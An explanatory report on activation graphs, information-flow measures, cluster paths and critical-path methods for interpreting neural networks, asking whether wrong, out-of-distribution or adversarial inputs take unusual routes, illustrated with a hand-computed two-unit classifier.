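# Tracing How Activations Flow Through Neural Networks, and Whether Wrong Answers Take Unusual Paths

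## How information moves through a network, and the ways an answer can go wrong

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing them through a series of layers. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a probability for each possible label. The hidden layers between them consist of small computing elements called units. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the rules by which the units combine their inputs. It adjusts the rules on many labelled examples until the outputs mostly match the labels. The trained network usually has far too many units for anyone to tell what each one is for.

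Anyone who runs a network can record every number that passes between its units. Several groups of researchers have drawn these records as graphs, with units as dots and the numbers passing between them as lines. Some hope the graphs can also reveal mistakes, because a network might reach its wrong answers by an unusual route. Whether it does depends a good deal on how we define a route and a mistake.

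### A network small enough to compute by hand

Take an invented classifier with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of the left and right halves of a picture, each between 0 and 3. The correct label is "left" if the left half is brighter and "right" if the right half is. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a fixed number (the weight of that connection) and adds up the products. It outputs the sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise, a rule known as ReLU. That output is the unit's activation:

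h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

So h₁ measures how far the left half outshines the right, and h₂ measures total brightness. The output layer computes one score per class:

left score = 2h₁ + h₂

right score = −h₁ + h₂ + 1

The final 1 is a bias, a number that does not depend on the input. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

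For a picture with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the activations are h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 3. The left score is 2 + 3 = 5 and the right score is −1 + 3 + 1 = 3. Softmax gives "left" a probability of e⁵/(e⁵ + e³), about 88%. Researchers call this highest probability the network's confidence.

The same calculation makes a graph. Each unit becomes a dot, and each line carries the activation at its start times the weight of the connection:

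| From | To h₁ | To h₂ | To left score | To right score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 2 | | |
| x₂ | −1 | 1 | | |
| h₁ | | | 2 | −1 |
| h₂ | | | 3 | 3 |

Adding up a column (plus the bias of 1 for the right score) gives back the numbers above, so nothing is lost in the redrawing. A different input picture would give different numbers on the same lines.

### Three meanings of "information flow"

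In this report, "contributions" are the products in this table. Gebhart and Schrater (2017) call them "information flow" in *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*. They take absolute values because a large negative product influences the next layer as much as a large positive one. In *Topological Uncertainty*, Lacombe, Ike and colleagues (2021) put the same absolute values on the lines of their activation graphs, which record one input's passage through the network. All the contributions can be computed exactly from a single run of the network.

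Contributions can also be misleading. In the example, h₂ makes the largest contributions to the output layer, adding 3 to each score, but it doesn't affect the answer because it raises both scores equally.

To see how much an activation influences the answer, one has to change it. Setting h₂ to zero makes the scores 2 and 0, which still gives "left" a probability of 88%. Setting h₁ to zero makes them 3 and 4, so the answer flips to "right" and the probability of "left" drops to 27%. This kind of influence is called causal effect. It too has been called "information flow", for instance in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008). *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) lists the usual replacements for an activation: zero, its average over a dataset, or its value on some other input. The choice of replacement can change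 the result. If brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 3, h₁ averages 0.5, and replacing its actual value of 1 with 0.5 leaves "left" ahead at 62%, whereas replacing it with zero flips the answer.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a network with its value from a run on another input. Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate it on a sound classifier that correctly labels one recording as rain and another as a vacuum cleaner. They ran the rain recording but replaced the output of one early module with the output it had produced for the vacuum cleaner. The vacuum-cleaner score rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the label changed. Replacing the output of any one of the first three such modules was enough to change the label. Each test requires another run of the network, so for large networks researchers often use an approximation called attribution patching, which multiplies the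 change in an activation by the gradient (the rate at which the output measure responds to small changes in that activation). This covers every unit with two forward runs and one backward run, but it assumes that the output measure changes roughly linearly with the activation.

The remaining meaning is statistical. Mutual information, written I(Y;T), is the number of bits by which seeing a layer's activations T reduces, on average, one's uncertainty about the label Y:

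I(Y;T) = Σ p(y,t) log₂ [ p(y,t) / (p(y) p(t)) ]

With evenly spread brightness the two labels are equally likely, so the label is worth one bit. Since h₁ is positive exactly when the left half is brighter, it carries the whole bit. Total brightness carries none, because swapping the two halves changes the label and leaves the total alone. Now add a spare unit h₃ that copies h₁ but whose outgoing weights are all zero, and the three meanings come apart completely:

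| Unit | Contribution to left / right score | Probability of "left" without the unit | Information about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 / −1 | 27% | 1 bit |
| h₂ | 3 / 3 | 88% (no change) | 0 bits |
| h₃ | 0 / 0 | 88% (no change) | 1 bit |

The spare unit follows a counterexample by Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* They also give the reverse case, a unit that carries no information about some variable but acts as a gate for another unit that does, so that removing the gate changes how the output depends on the variable. In practice the two quantities were not strangers. In networks trained on biased data, the connections that carried more information about a protected attribute such as gender were also the ones whose removal reduced the output's bias most. (Their measure multiplies mutual information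 by the size of the weight, which a unit like h₃ would not survive.)

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's refusals to show what different kinds of evidence support. If activations at some layer correlate with refusing, one can use them to detect refusal. Showing that the layer produces the refusal takes an intervention, and even a successful intervention leaves open whether this is the only mechanism and whether it works on new prompts. Correlation is therefore enough for flagging likely errors, but explaining or repairing them requires more evidence.

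### Why mutual information is hard to estimate

The one-bit answers above were easy to find because the network has two hidden units and the distribution of inputs is known. Measuring information in real layers is harder. A trained network is normally deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same activations. As Geiger (2020) explains in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, two different images in a dataset almost always produce different activations. The activations therefore identify the image, and the image identifies its label, so on that dataset every layer has exactly as much information about the label as the input had, for almost any choice of weights. The information between a layer and the input is equally unhelpful. It is infinite for continuous inputs under many common activation functions, and it equals the logarithm of the dataset's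 size if one counts only the images in the dataset.

Published curves nevertheless rise and fall during training because researchers estimate the quantity after rounding the activations. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), which popularised such curves, sorted each activation into one of 30 equal intervals. Geiger illustrates the problem with rounding using 512 points in four equally common classes, where the label carries 2 bits of information. Intervals so wide that all the clusters fall together give an estimate near zero. Intervals that separate the classes give 2 bits. Intervals narrow enough to isolate every point also give 2 bits, but that estimate doesn't show how the network has arranged its classes.

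Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, concluded that the rounded estimate actually measures clustering, or how tightly a layer groups inputs of the same class. To get a well-defined quantity, they added random noise to every hidden unit. A little noise barely affected accuracy. A digit classifier made about 50 validation errors without noise and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, but 2,200 at 0.5. The method needs many samples. The theoretical guarantee required 4 billion for one experiment, but they used 4 million after checking that more did not change the result.

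Another option is to record only whether each unit is on or off, which makes the number of possible patterns finite, though still enormous. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, calculate that 10,000 images are enough for a layer of about ten on/off units. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports the same limit for on/off patterns in ReLU networks: once nearly every image has its own pattern, the estimate rises to the full information in the label "whether or not the network has learned class structure".

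Mutual information can be estimated accurately even in high dimensions. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025), several thousand examples were enough to recover the true 3.3 bits shared by pairs of noisy 784-pixel images that had only the digit they showed in common. That setting, however, has real noise and a simple shared cause. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead measure how much information a predictor with limited computational power can extract. Computation can increase this usable information, which fits the intuition that later layers make a label easier to read.

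Mutual information is also limited as a way to find mistakes because it is an average over many inputs, so it cannot by itself show that one input took an unusual path. Even maximum mutual information with the label does not guarantee correct answers. The hidden layer of the two-unit network contains the full bit of information about the label, but the network still gets about one picture in ten wrong because the bias makes it answer "right" whenever the left half is brighter by less than a third.

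### Three kinds of failure

One of those pictures is x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1.8, which the network labels "right" with 60% confidence. This is a misclassification, meaning a wrong label on an ordinary input like those the network was trained on. Another example is a digit classifier that outputs 9 for a handwritten 4 because the upper strokes nearly meet.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is of a kind absent from the training data. A printed letter A is OOD for the digit classifier, which cannot label it correctly because all its labels are digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested such inputs on a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its average confidence was 92% on printed letters, 91% on random noise, and 86% on the real digits it got wrong. The two-unit network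 is also highly confident on inputs far outside its range. For brightnesses of 20 and 10, its confidence exceeds 99.9999% because the gap between the scores grows with the inputs.

An adversarial input is an ordinary input that someone has altered slightly to make the network err. Gebhart and Schrater altered MNIST digits so that the network labelled each one as the next digit up, for example a 3 as a 4. The attack searches for the smallest change to the pixels that produces the chosen wrong label. The attacker can also set how far the wrong label's score must exceed the others, which controls how confident the mistake looks.

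An ordinary misclassification may involve an image that resembles the wrong class. An adversarial image still looks like its true class to a person, while an OOD image may resemble no class. These differences matter for any detector that looks at paths, because there is no obvious reason why all three should disturb a network in the same way.

### Confidence, and how to score a detector

The simplest detector ignores the inside of the network and flags answers with low confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this confidence baseline, and five years later *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still called it "nontrivial to surpass". Ten invented cases show how to grade it:

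| Confidence (%) | 99 | 98 | 97 | 96 | 93 | 88 | 80 | 70 | 65 | 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. With four errors and six correct answers, there are 24 pairs. The detector rates the error at 97% as more suspicious than two of the correct answers, the error at 80% as more suspicious than five, and each of the other two errors as more suspicious than all six. That makes 19 pairs out of 24, an AUROC of 79%, compared with 50% for guessing.

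FPR@95 is the share of good cases that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the bad ones. With only four errors, catching 95% means catching all four, so the detector must flag every answer with a confidence of 97% or below. It then also flags four of the six correct answers, which makes FPR@95 67%. If it could miss the error at 97%, it would flag only one correct answer. A single confident mistake can therefore raise FPR@95 sharply while the AUROC stays respectable.

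FPR@95 is easy to misread because, unlike AUROC, it depends on whether errors or correct answers count as the "positive" class. If correct answers are the positive class instead, FPR@95 is the share of errors the detector accepts when it accepts at least 95% of the correct answers. In the same ten cases, that is two out of four errors, or 50%.

Even a high AUROC can also mislead when errors are rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel report AUROCs for detecting misclassifications of 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 87% on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes). The MNIST network misclassified only 169 of its 10,000 test digits (1.69%). A detector that caught 95% of those errors while flagging 10% of the correct answers would raise about 160 true alarms and 980 false ones.

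### Four claims about unusual paths

The idea that an unusual path warns of a wrong answer is really several ideas:

1. Inputs of one class, or one task, share a typical path.
2. Inputs that the network answers wrongly leave that path.
3. The departure tells more about errors than output confidence does.
4. A departure learned from one kind of error recognises other kinds.

Lacombe and colleagues nearly assert the first three together. Their score is low when an input activates the network much as training inputs with the same predicted label did. They treat a high score as a sign that the input is OOD, which the final layer's confidence may not reveal. They also observed a link between their score and accuracy, but say it isn't guaranteed without further assumptions about the data.

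Any of the four can be false on its own. If there is no typical path, a detector trained on examples might still tell the graphs of right and wrong answers apart, but "leaving the path" would wrongly describe what it had found. One reason for caution comes from Gebhart and Schrater, who compared summaries of the graphs for three images: an ordinary 1, a 1 altered so that the network labelled it 7, and a 7 altered so that it was labelled 1. The summaries for the ordinary 1 and the altered 1 looked more alike than those for the two images labelled 1. If graphs reflect an image's appearance in this way, an altered 1 should stand out among the 7s, but a 4 that really looks like a 9 should not stand out among the 9s.

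The two-unit network makes the second kind of error. It mislabels the picture (2, 1.8), which produces activations of 0.2 and 3.8. The mirror image (1.8, 2), which it correctly labels "right", produces 0 and 3.8. The two graphs are nearly the same, so a wrong answer can follow almost the same path as a correct one. Confidence separates the two pictures somewhat better, at 60% for the wrong answer and 73% for the correct one.

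Even when wrong answers do take unusual paths, the paths may reveal nothing beyond what the network's confidence already shows. The contributions reaching the output layer, plus the biases, sum to the scores that softmax converts into confidence. A graph that includes these contributions therefore already contains the confidence information, and a detector built on it could score well for that reason alone. A fair test compares this detector with the confidence baseline on the same network and the same inputs.

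A detector that catches one kind of error may not catch another. For example, a detector trained on adversarial images might learn patterns specific to one attack, which a badly written 4 doesn't have.

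## Building and drawing a graph of one forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. Its activation graph has a dot for every input, hidden unit and output, and a line, called an edge, for every connection. If x(i) is the activation of unit i and W(i,j) is the weight of its connection to unit j, the edge between them has the weight

|W(i,j) · x(i)|

This is the contribution from the two-unit network's table without its sign. The graph therefore doesn't show that h₁ lowers the right score, and it has no edge for the bias, so adding up the edges doesn't give the scores.

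*Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton, 2019) calls this graph "induced" because it depends on the input. A static graph of the weights alone is the same for every input, so it can't show how the network reached a particular answer. In the induced graph, a unit's outgoing edges have zero weight when the unit is off. For the mirror-image picture (1, 2), h₁ outputs zero, so both of its edges to the scores have zero weight.

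### One graph, or one per layer

Gebhart and colleagues put the whole network into a single graph. Lacombe and colleagues use the same edge weights but build a separate graph for each pair of neighbouring layers. The single graph contains chains of edges from input to output, which most people would call paths. It can also become very large, and using it means ranking edges from different layers against each other, which is risky.

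Suppose we multiply every weight into the two-unit network's hidden layer by ten and divide every weight out of it by ten. The two factors cancel, so the network's answers don't change. But the four edges into the hidden layer are now ten times as heavy, and all of them outrank every edge into the output layer. A list of the network's strongest edges would therefore look very different. With a separate graph for each layer, the rescaling doesn't change the order of the edges within each graph.

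Lacombe and colleagues then reduce each graph to a sorted list of edge weights, from which they compute topological uncertainty, their score for spotting unfamiliar inputs. The list doesn't record which units the edges joined, so two inputs could activate entirely different units and still produce the same list. A graph therefore counts as unusual if its edge weights are unusual, whatever route the input took.

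Networks for photographs usually contain convolutional layers. In such a layer, a small grid of weights called a filter slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. To draw this as a graph, Gebhart and colleagues "unroll" the filter, which means writing out a separate edge for every position where it applies. Take a row of four pixels with values 5, 2, 2 and 6, and a filter that subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbour. It has three positions, so it produces three outputs: 3, 0 and −4. The unrolled edges are:

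| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Pixel 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Pixel 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Pixel 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Half of the entries are zero because the filter never covers those pixels at those positions, and one can leave those edges out. Output 2 has two edges of weight 2 even though its value is zero, because the contributions cancel but the edge weights are absolute values, which drop the signs. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small patch. Gebhart and colleagues treat it in much the same way, with the maximum as the value passed on.

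Unrolling greatly increases the number of edges. The first layer of their digit classifier has three 5×5 filters with 75 weights in total, which become 43,200 edges on a 28×28 image.

### Graphs with other dots and other edges

Researchers also draw graphs of networks in which the dots and edges stand for quite different things:

| Graph | A dot is | An edge measures | Made from |
|---|---|---|---|
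| Activation graph | a unit | the size of one unit's contribution to another | one input |
| Co-activation graph | a unit | how closely two activations rise and fall together | many inputs |
| Cluster-path diagram | a group of similar activation patterns in one layer | how many inputs belong to both groups | many inputs |
| GRAPHIC | a class | how often a simple classifier takes one class for the other | many inputs |

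A co-activation graph has an edge between two units whenever their activations are strongly enough correlated across many inputs. The edges don't show which units feed which, though the graph can look like a wiring diagram. For example, the spare unit h₃ copies h₁ and has outgoing weights of zero. The two have a correlation of 1, so they get the strongest possible edge, although neither feeds the other and h₃ influences nothing. The network combines h₁ and h₂ in both of its scores, but they get no edge when brightness is spread evenly, because their correlation is then exactly zero.

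The edges also depend on the choice of inputs. If the right half of every picture is black, h₁ and h₂ both equal the brightness of the left half, and their correlation rises from 0 to 1 in the same network. A co-activation graph can help find units that respond to similar things, but it can't show the route one input took, because a single forward pass gives no correlations.

Cluster paths do assign a route to each input. İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022), in *PathFinder*, introduced the idea, and Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, developed it into a method with its own measures of quality. The construction goes as follows:

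1. Run the training data through the network and record the activations at several chosen layers.
2. In each of these layers, sort the inputs into K groups with similar activations. Both papers use k-means, an algorithm that looks for K central points such that each input's activations lie close to one of them.
3. For a new input, find the nearest central point in each layer and write down its number.

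An input that lands in cluster 2, then 1, then 2, then 4 has the path 2→1→2→4. The numbers are only labels, so the two 2s are unrelated. An edge between clusters in neighbouring layers shows the number of inputs that belong to both. It doesn't measure anything passing from one group of units to another, so Kroeger and Bindschaedler claim correlation rather than causal evidence about particular units.

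The number of possible paths grows quickly with the number of clusters per layer, K. Four layers with four clusters each allow 256 paths, and four layers with ten clusters each allow 10,000. To choose K, Kroeger and Bindschaedler train a second, simpler model to predict the network's answer from the path alone, and take the smallest K beyond which the predictions stop improving much. They also look at what the clusters contain. In one experiment, they trained a network on photographs of cats and dogs after adding a red patch to most of the cats and a blue patch to most of the dogs. They used three clusters in the last layer, even though the network had only two answers, because they kept finding a third group of images, with patches of random colours and a nearly even mix of cats and dogs. With two clusters, that group would have been absorbed into the others. The final setting allowed 24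 paths, of which three accounted for nearly all of the 10,000 images.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler assume that inputs with the same path go through the same intermediate concepts and that the network treats them similarly. This hypothesis can fail in the cases that matter most for finding errors. In the two-unit network, for example, any reasonably coarse clustering would give the mislabelled picture (2, 1.8) the same path as its correctly labelled mirror image.

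*The Confusion is Real* (Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAPHIC, a method that draws a graph whose dots are classes. It trains a linear classifier (one that only computes weighted sums) to predict the network's final answers from the activations of one hidden layer, then runs the classifier on images it wasn't trained on. The edge from class A to class B is weighted by the fraction of A's images that the classifier labels B. Correct labels get no edge. Repeating this for different layers and stages of training gives a series of graphs that show which classes become easier to tell apart.

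Fröhlich and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-50, a widely used image network they had trained on CIFAR-100. In the graph for an early layer, a strong edge ran from "flatfish" to "man", but not from "man" to "flatfish", because many of the flatfish photographs show an angler holding up his catch. Another strong edge ran from maples to oaks. The maples in the dataset often have red or yellow autumn leaves and the oaks are mostly green, so the researchers suspected that the network relied on colour. They tested this by recolouring the leaves in ten photographs. The network then correctly classified a maple it had previously misclassified as an oak, and the probability of "oak" fell consistently for the recoloured oaks.

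The edge pointed to the problem, but only the recolouring showed that leaf colour affects the answer. An edge in an early layer doesn't imply that the finished network makes the mistake, since later layers may separate classes that a linear classifier can't distinguish at that layer. A GRAPHIC edge also doesn't show which units are responsible or how any one image went through the network.

### Fitting the graph on a screen

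The small digit classifier of Gebhart and colleagues has roughly 457,000 edges, of which 371,712 lie in a single fully connected layer. A typical modern image network is far larger, with hundreds of layers and millions of neurons (units) in each, according to Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. In a full drawing of such a network, the edges would be too dense to tell apart.

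Their answer is a tool called AEVis, which they designed with two members of a team that had won competitions in attacking image classifiers. It selects the units that matter most to a prediction, together called a datapath, and displays them at three levels of detail. The top level shows about 50 layers or groups of layers, with small plots of how similar the datapaths of normal and adversarial images are in each. Choosing a layer opens a view of its feature maps. A feature map is the output of one filter at all of its positions, so its units all respond to the same pattern. Nested rectangles separate the feature maps that both datapaths use from those that only one uses. Choosing a feature map shows its units as a heat map, along with the parts of images that activate them most. To find these parts, the tool covers one 8×8 patch of pixels at a time and measures how much the activation changes.

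The levels let a user trace a problem backwards. For an adversarial image of a panda, Liu and colleagues found that a feature map for the panda's face had not responded, and neither had an earlier one for its ears. In an extended paper of the same name, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) replaced the top level with a river-like drawing in which the datapaths of different images split and merge. The drawing helps to answer a question from one of the experts about whether an adversarial image goes wrong at particular points or gradually, layer by layer.

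*DeepDataProfiler* (Praggastis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that also starts from individual inputs. The tool builds "profile graphs", which contain only the most influential units and weight the edges between them by contribution. Each node can be a single activation or a whole slice of a layer, such as a feature map. Using slices makes the graph much smaller. Nodes keep their positions in the network, so users can compare the graphs of different inputs. To suggest what a unit responds to, the tool generates an artificial image that activates it strongly.

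Another way to reduce clutter is to summarise whole classes, as Hohman and colleagues did in Summit (2019). Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2025) write in *ChannelExplorer* that Summit examined how many neurons different classes activate and linked them into "activation pathways". Their own tool places a scatterplot, a similarity table and a heat map inside each layer's box, so users can compare several layers side by side. They criticise most overviews for displaying only three to five of a network's thousands of feature maps. Class summaries show what is typical, so finding an unusual route taken by one image requires comparing that image's own graph with the summary.

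### Reading one diagram

İrsoy and Alpaydın draw cluster paths as Sankey diagrams, which engineers use to show flows of energy or material. The width of each band is proportional to the amount that flows. One of their examples is a digit classifier with three hidden layers that labels 99.25% of the MNIST test digits correctly. The left column of the diagram has 30 clusters from the second hidden layer, the middle column has 15 from the third, and the right column has the ten digits. Each digit has its own colour. The network has 156,800 connections between the second and third hidden layers, but the diagram has at most 450 pairs of clusters to join between them.

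Start at the 0 on the right and follow its dark blue band to the left. Almost all of it comes from cluster 7 in the middle column, which in turn receives it from four clusters on the left:

| Path | Share of all zeros |
|---|---|
| 17→7→0 | 27.0% |
| 15→7→0 | 24.9% |
| 23→7→0 | 23.2% |
| 8→7→0 | 22.2% |

Together, the four paths cover 97.3% of the zeros in the training data. The average image in each left-hand cluster is a 0 in a different handwriting style. The graph therefore shows, as far as 15 clusters can, that the second hidden layer keeps these styles apart and the third brings them together.

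A very thin blue line, representing 0.14% of cases, also runs to the 0 from cluster 3, which otherwise feeds almost entirely into the 6. İrsoy and Alpaydın regard such images as outliers that follow an unusual path, so this diagram directly illustrates the idea that unusual paths might indicate mistakes. But they show only a few examples of rare transitions and don't report whether the network gets those images wrong more often. An oddly written 0 could take a rare path and still be correctly classified as a 0.

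The same kind of diagram can show time instead of depth. İrsoy and Alpaydın trained another network to recognise digits by reading pen movements one step at a time. At first, the 2s, 3s and 7s mostly share a cluster because all three begin with a similar curve at the top right. The 7s separate once the stroke has gone far enough down, and the 3s separate from the 2s later. Here the point where the bands split has a clear meaning because it is roughly where the pen has drawn enough to tell the digits apart.

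### When the picture misleads

Most displays leave out weak edges, and the cut-off can change which explanation the graph suggests. For the picture (2, 1) in the two-unit network, keeping only edges of weight 3 or more leaves two edges, both from h₂. The graph then wrongly suggests that total brightness produces the answer. Lowering the cut-off to 2 adds a chain from the left half of the picture through h₁ to the left score. The graph still omits the right half, which the network has to compare with the left, so the explanation looks sensible but is incomplete. All the edges appear once the cut-off is lowered to 1.

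Weak edges can also matter together, since a hundred contributions of 0.1 add more to a score than one of 5. Gebhart and colleagues argue against choosing any single cut-off because the information that decides a class may be spread across many small activations. They instead add the edges one by one, from heaviest to lightest, and record how separate pieces of the graph join up.

Grouping has similar problems. K-means returns as many clusters as the user requests, whether or not the activations fall into natural groups. Praggastis and colleagues sorted the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, into three groups by the overlap of their profile graphs, and got objects, mammals and other animals. These groups are plausible, but the researchers set the number of groups in advance. Fröhlich and colleagues found that confusions stayed mostly within groups when they divided the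 classes in their confusion graphs into natural and man-made things, but the pattern was weak when they used the dataset's own 20 categories. They attribute part of the difference to the sizes of the groups.

A graph's layout can also suggest similarities that may not exist. İrsoy and Alpaydın arrange the clusters in each column to make the diagram readable, so neighbouring clusters need not be similar. In AEVis, a problem arises before anything is drawn. Cao and colleagues point out that several units may play similar roles, so an image doesn't have a unique datapath, and random differences between equally good selections can obscure where the datapaths of two images diverge. They therefore favour selections in which normal and adversarial images share feature maps. This makes the splits easier to see, but where they appear presumably depends in part on how strongly the method favours sharing.

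Even a complete and carefully drawn graph can direct attention to the wrong units. Liu and colleagues ran a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog through ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, and ranked the feature maps by activation, as many researchers do. The most active map responded to a ball in the picture, and the second most active responded to dogs' heads.

An activation graph multiplies each activation by a weight, which can help here because a strongly active unit with small outgoing weights gets light edges. It isn't a complete solution, since the edges from h₂ are heavy but irrelevant. Liu and colleagues ranked the feature maps again by an estimate of how much the prediction depended on each one. The feature map that responded to the ball dropped out of the top five, and four of the new top five responded to parts of a dog, such as the ears and head. The other responded to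 white stripes with black edges, which they couldn't explain until they looked at more photographs and noticed that these sheepdogs have a white strip between their dark eyes.

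## Finding the path that decides one output

An activation graph contains every unit that was on during a forward pass, including many that made no difference to the answer. To find only the units that mattered, researchers look for a critical path, a small set of units and connections that they judge sufficient to produce the network's output for one input. Despite the name, most methods return a branching sub-network instead of a single chain. The methods also use different criteria for what makes a unit critical. For one picture in the two-unit network, two of the methods below return paths that share no hidden units.

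### The smallest set of units that preserves the answer

The datapaths in AEVis, the tool for comparing normal and adversarial images, rest on the most direct definition. Cao and colleagues look for the smallest set of units that gives nearly the same prediction when the rest of the network is silent. If S is a set of units, they choose the S that minimises

(p(x) − p(x; S))² + λ|S|

Here p(x) is the full network's prediction for the input x, p(x; S) is the prediction from the units in S alone, and |S| is the number of units in S. The first term penalises a change in the prediction, and the second adds a penalty of λ for every unit kept.

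The two-unit network has only four possible sets, so we can try them all. Take the picture (2, 1), let p be the probability of "left", and set λ to 0.1:

| Units kept | Probability of "left" | Squared change | Price of units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | 88% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| h₁ | 88% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| h₂ | 27% | 0.37 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| neither | 27% | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |

The datapath is h₁ alone, because h₂ raises both scores equally. But this result depends on λ, the penalty for each unit kept. If λ is above 0.37, the total penalty is lowest when no units are kept, even though the answer is then wrong.

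Trying every set of units is impossible in a large network, since n units have 2ⁿ subsets. Cao and colleagues simplify the search by selecting whole feature maps instead of single units. They also give each feature map a multiplier between 0 and 1, which they can adjust gradually, instead of choosing only whether to keep or remove it.

The same search can explain a hidden feature map. The objective then preserves that feature map's activation instead of the final prediction, and the search returns the earlier feature maps it depends on. When Cao and colleagues tried to preserve a whole feature map, strong features elsewhere in the image pushed the relevant ones down the ranking, so they let users select the part of the image they want to explain.

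### Learned gates

The multipliers come from an earlier method. Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, attached "control gates" to a trained network and learned a separate set of gate values for each image. The procedure is:

1. Give each channel (another word for a feature map) a gate, a number that multiplies its output. Start every gate at 1, so that the network behaves as before.
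2. Run the image and compare the gated network's output with the original output.
3. Leave the network's own weights alone and adjust the gates to keep the two outputs close while making the gates as small as possible.
4. Repeat until the gates settle, then list their values layer by layer. The channels whose gates are still above zero form the path.

If g stands for all the gates and L measures the difference between two outputs, step 3 minimises

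L(y(x), y(x; g)) + λ Σ gₖ, with every gₖ ≥ 0

The penalty on the sum pushes many gates all the way to zero, which is what makes the path small.

Wang, Su and colleagues put gates on the channels of all five convolutional layers in AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012. *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (Qiu, Leng and colleagues, 2019) reports that this gives 1,152 numbers per image, compared with 15,104 for ResNet-50, and that the gates range from 0 to 10. A gate can therefore make a channel several times stronger than it was in the original run, so its value doesn't simply measure how much the channel contributed. The multipliers in AEVis can't strengthen a channel because they stop at 1.

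### Working backwards from the answer

Learning gates means training on every image separately. Qiu and colleagues wanted something faster, and took the idea from software engineering, where compilers record which blocks of a program run most often. Their method, the effective path, uses only the numbers from the original forward pass. It starts at the output unit of the predicted class:

1. List the contributions to the unit.
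2. Sort them from largest to smallest.
3. Keep the fewest contributions that add up to at least a share θ of the unit's value.
4. Do the same for every earlier unit that supplied one of these contributions, and continue back to the input.

Suppose a unit has a value of 10 and receives contributions of 6, 3, 2 and −1. At θ = 0.5, the kept contributions must add up to at least 5, so the path includes only the 6. At θ = 0.8, they must add up to at least 8, so it includes the 6 and the 3. Even at θ = 1, it includes only the 6, 3 and 2, which add up to 11. If we ignore biases, the positive contributions always add up to at least the unit's value, so the rule never selects a negative one.

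In a convolutional layer, the ranking covers only the inputs under the filter at that position. For max pooling, the rule keeps only the largest input. ResNets have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next few layers. A unit before a skip connection joins the path if either the next layer or the layer the connection leads to selects it.

The result is a yes or no for every connection, so the paths for different images are easy to merge. The merged path includes every connection that is in any of the individual paths. Qiu and colleagues build their class paths this way. They argue that gates can't be merged this directly because the same channel can have a different value for every image.

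The effective path is badly wrong for the picture (2, 1). The left score is 5, to which h₁ contributes 2 and h₂ contributes 3. At θ = 0.5 the contributions must reach 2.5, so the path includes only h₂, the unit that makes no difference to the answer. Of h₂'s value of 3, 2 comes from the left half of the picture, so the complete path runs from the left half through h₂ to the left score. Raising θ to 0.8 adds h₁, but the path still omits the connection from the right half to h₁ because that contribution is negative.

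The rule explains the size of one class's score, but the answer depends on the difference between scores. One remedy would be to start from the left score minus the right score. The contributions from h₂ then cancel, and the path goes through h₁. Qiu and colleagues also trace a path from the runner-up class, but they use it to detect adversarial images and don't subtract one score from the other.

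### One neuron per layer

Unlike convolutional networks, vision transformers cut an image into patches. Each layer exchanges information between the patches, then processes each patch with a small feed-forward network. In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for a chain of neurons, one from each layer's feed-forward network.

Wang, Liu and colleagues had first ranked neurons individually in two models with almost the same structure, fine-tuned on the same photographs after different kinds of pretraining. The most influential neurons in one model were in nearly the opposite layers from those in the other. The researchers assumed that each layer should have at least one important neuron for information to flow through, and concluded that individual rankings miss part of the route. But transformers also have skip connections, so information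 can bypass a feed-forward network altogether.

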